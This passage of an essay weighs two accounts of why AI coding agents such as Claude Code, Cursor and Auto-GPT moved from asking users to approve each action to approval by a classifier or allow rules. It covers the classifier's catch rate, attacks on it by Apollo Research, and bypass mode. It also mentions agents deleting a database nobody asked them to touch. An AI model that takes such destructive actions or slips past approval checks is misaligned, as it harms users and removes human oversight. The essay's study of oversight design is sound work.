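This explanation also fits the order of events better than the idea that each step led to the next. Vendors offered a way to turn off the prompts very early, but Anthropic didn't stop asking by default until it had another reviewer to replace the person. OpenAI's browser agents could take routine steps without approval from their first release. They reached a similar arrangement without loosening the rules step by step, which suggests that long tasks and tired users would have led there anyway.

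Each part of this account has a weakness. The StrongDM team was describing the correctness of the code, but an agent can write correct code and still delete a database nobody asked it to touch. The team had also noticed the improvement through Cursor's YOLO mode, so its experience with an early relaxation of approval made it comfortable with a later one. This is reasonable learning, and it is also an example of Volokh's first mechanism.

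The poor catch rate can't have been the reason for the earlier steps, because Anthropic published it only in August 2026. Auto-GPT's users could skip approval in 2023, when agents were much less reliable. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security incidents were more likely to skip close review, so caution did not always follow the evidence. In May 2026, Willison wrote in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he was uneasy about his own habits. He had tried to keep vibe coding, in which people accept an agent's code without reading it, separate from agentic engineering, in which professionals direct and check the agent.

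### What would separate the two explanations

If people were learning from evidence, a company should be able to say beforehand what result would justify relaxing its approval rules. In its March post, Anthropic named no catch rate at which auto mode would become the default. It wrote only that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". If Anthropic had published a threshold then, the August result would have been much more convincing, because nobody could have suspected the company of choosing the comparison afterwards.

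Permissions should also vary with measured reliability, and some do. Auto mode ignores broad allow rules for interpreters, and after Apollo Research's attacks Anthropic gave the classifier more information before making auto mode the default. The October extension to most other Claude apps fits this pattern less well, because the data Anthropic published with it covered only Claude Code.

Finally, people who learn from evidence sometimes go back to tighter control. The history has more of these reversals than a slippery slope would suggest, though most are small. Cursor restored its allowlist after dropping it. Grigorev took back control of Terraform after losing his database. Several of the customers Anthropic chose to present in August also switch out of auto mode or restrict it for particular work.

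- Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call himself when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic" a mistake would be.
- Zhou goes back to approving actions when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.
- Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him.

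All three exceptions concern actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. This close match with the stakes favours the learning explanation. The exceptions also fit Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes yourself. But that advice helps only people who know about it and notice when their work has become high-stakes. Grigorev did not notice, because he thought he was removing duplicates.

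The December copy of Anthropic's documentation lists actions that Claude Code is built not to approve automatically in any mode, including bypass. They include actions covered by the user's own "ask" rules, deletions of critical folders, and connections to outside services that an organisation has set to "ask". A newer setting makes Claude Code ask before recognised commands read files outside the project, even in bypass mode. It needs a later version than the one that Trajectory Labs tested in July 2026, so Anthropic was still adding reasons to ask while it was removing others.

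Most of these stops exist only if a user or an administrator sets them up. The prompt for deleting critical folders is built in. Allow rules cannot switch it off, but the user can in bypass mode, where no second model would catch a mistaken deletion.

None of the reversals restored per-action approval for ordinary work, and neither Anthropic nor Cursor has gone back to asking about every action by default. This could be because each step led to the next, or because the companies correctly judged that the old default didn't work.

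### Where no person decides

Some of these steps may differ in kind, so that a person could accept all the earlier ones and still have a reason to stop. The obvious candidate is the step at which an action runs without anyone having decided on it. Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used agents, already allowed this in its continuous mode in the spring of 2023, so if that step was the decisive one, it came before most of this history.

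Early users who typed `--continuous` or saved an allow rule had chosen to let a class of actions through, even if carelessly. So had anyone who turned on auto mode in March. From August, a user could start a session without having approved the action, the rule that let it through or the use of a second model. They received a notice, but someone who dismisses a notice has decided very little. Vonk raised this objection, and it applies however well the classifier performs.

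Unlike a classifier, an allow rule also lets the user know beforehand which commands will run. A person who allows `git commit` knows this even if they misjudge the effects, as people do with Python. A classifier interprets the request and infers what the user would consent to, so nobody, including Anthropic, can list in advance everything it will let through.

Zhou's abandoned prototype shows that agents could have kept asking people about sensitive actions only. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% or so and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Auto mode lets the model decide the sensitive cases too, and hands control to the person only after repeated blocks or when the agent decides to ask. With 200 actions a day, Zhou's design would have produced about 20 questions. Answering them would take 11 minutes at 33 seconds each, the time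 people needed for Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt.

It is unclear whether those 11 minutes would have made anyone safer, since people in Yan's study often approved actions that a model had referred to them. But if someone had been asked, that person would have seen the request and could explain why it went ahead. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", and this remains true under auto mode, even for actions users were never asked to approve.
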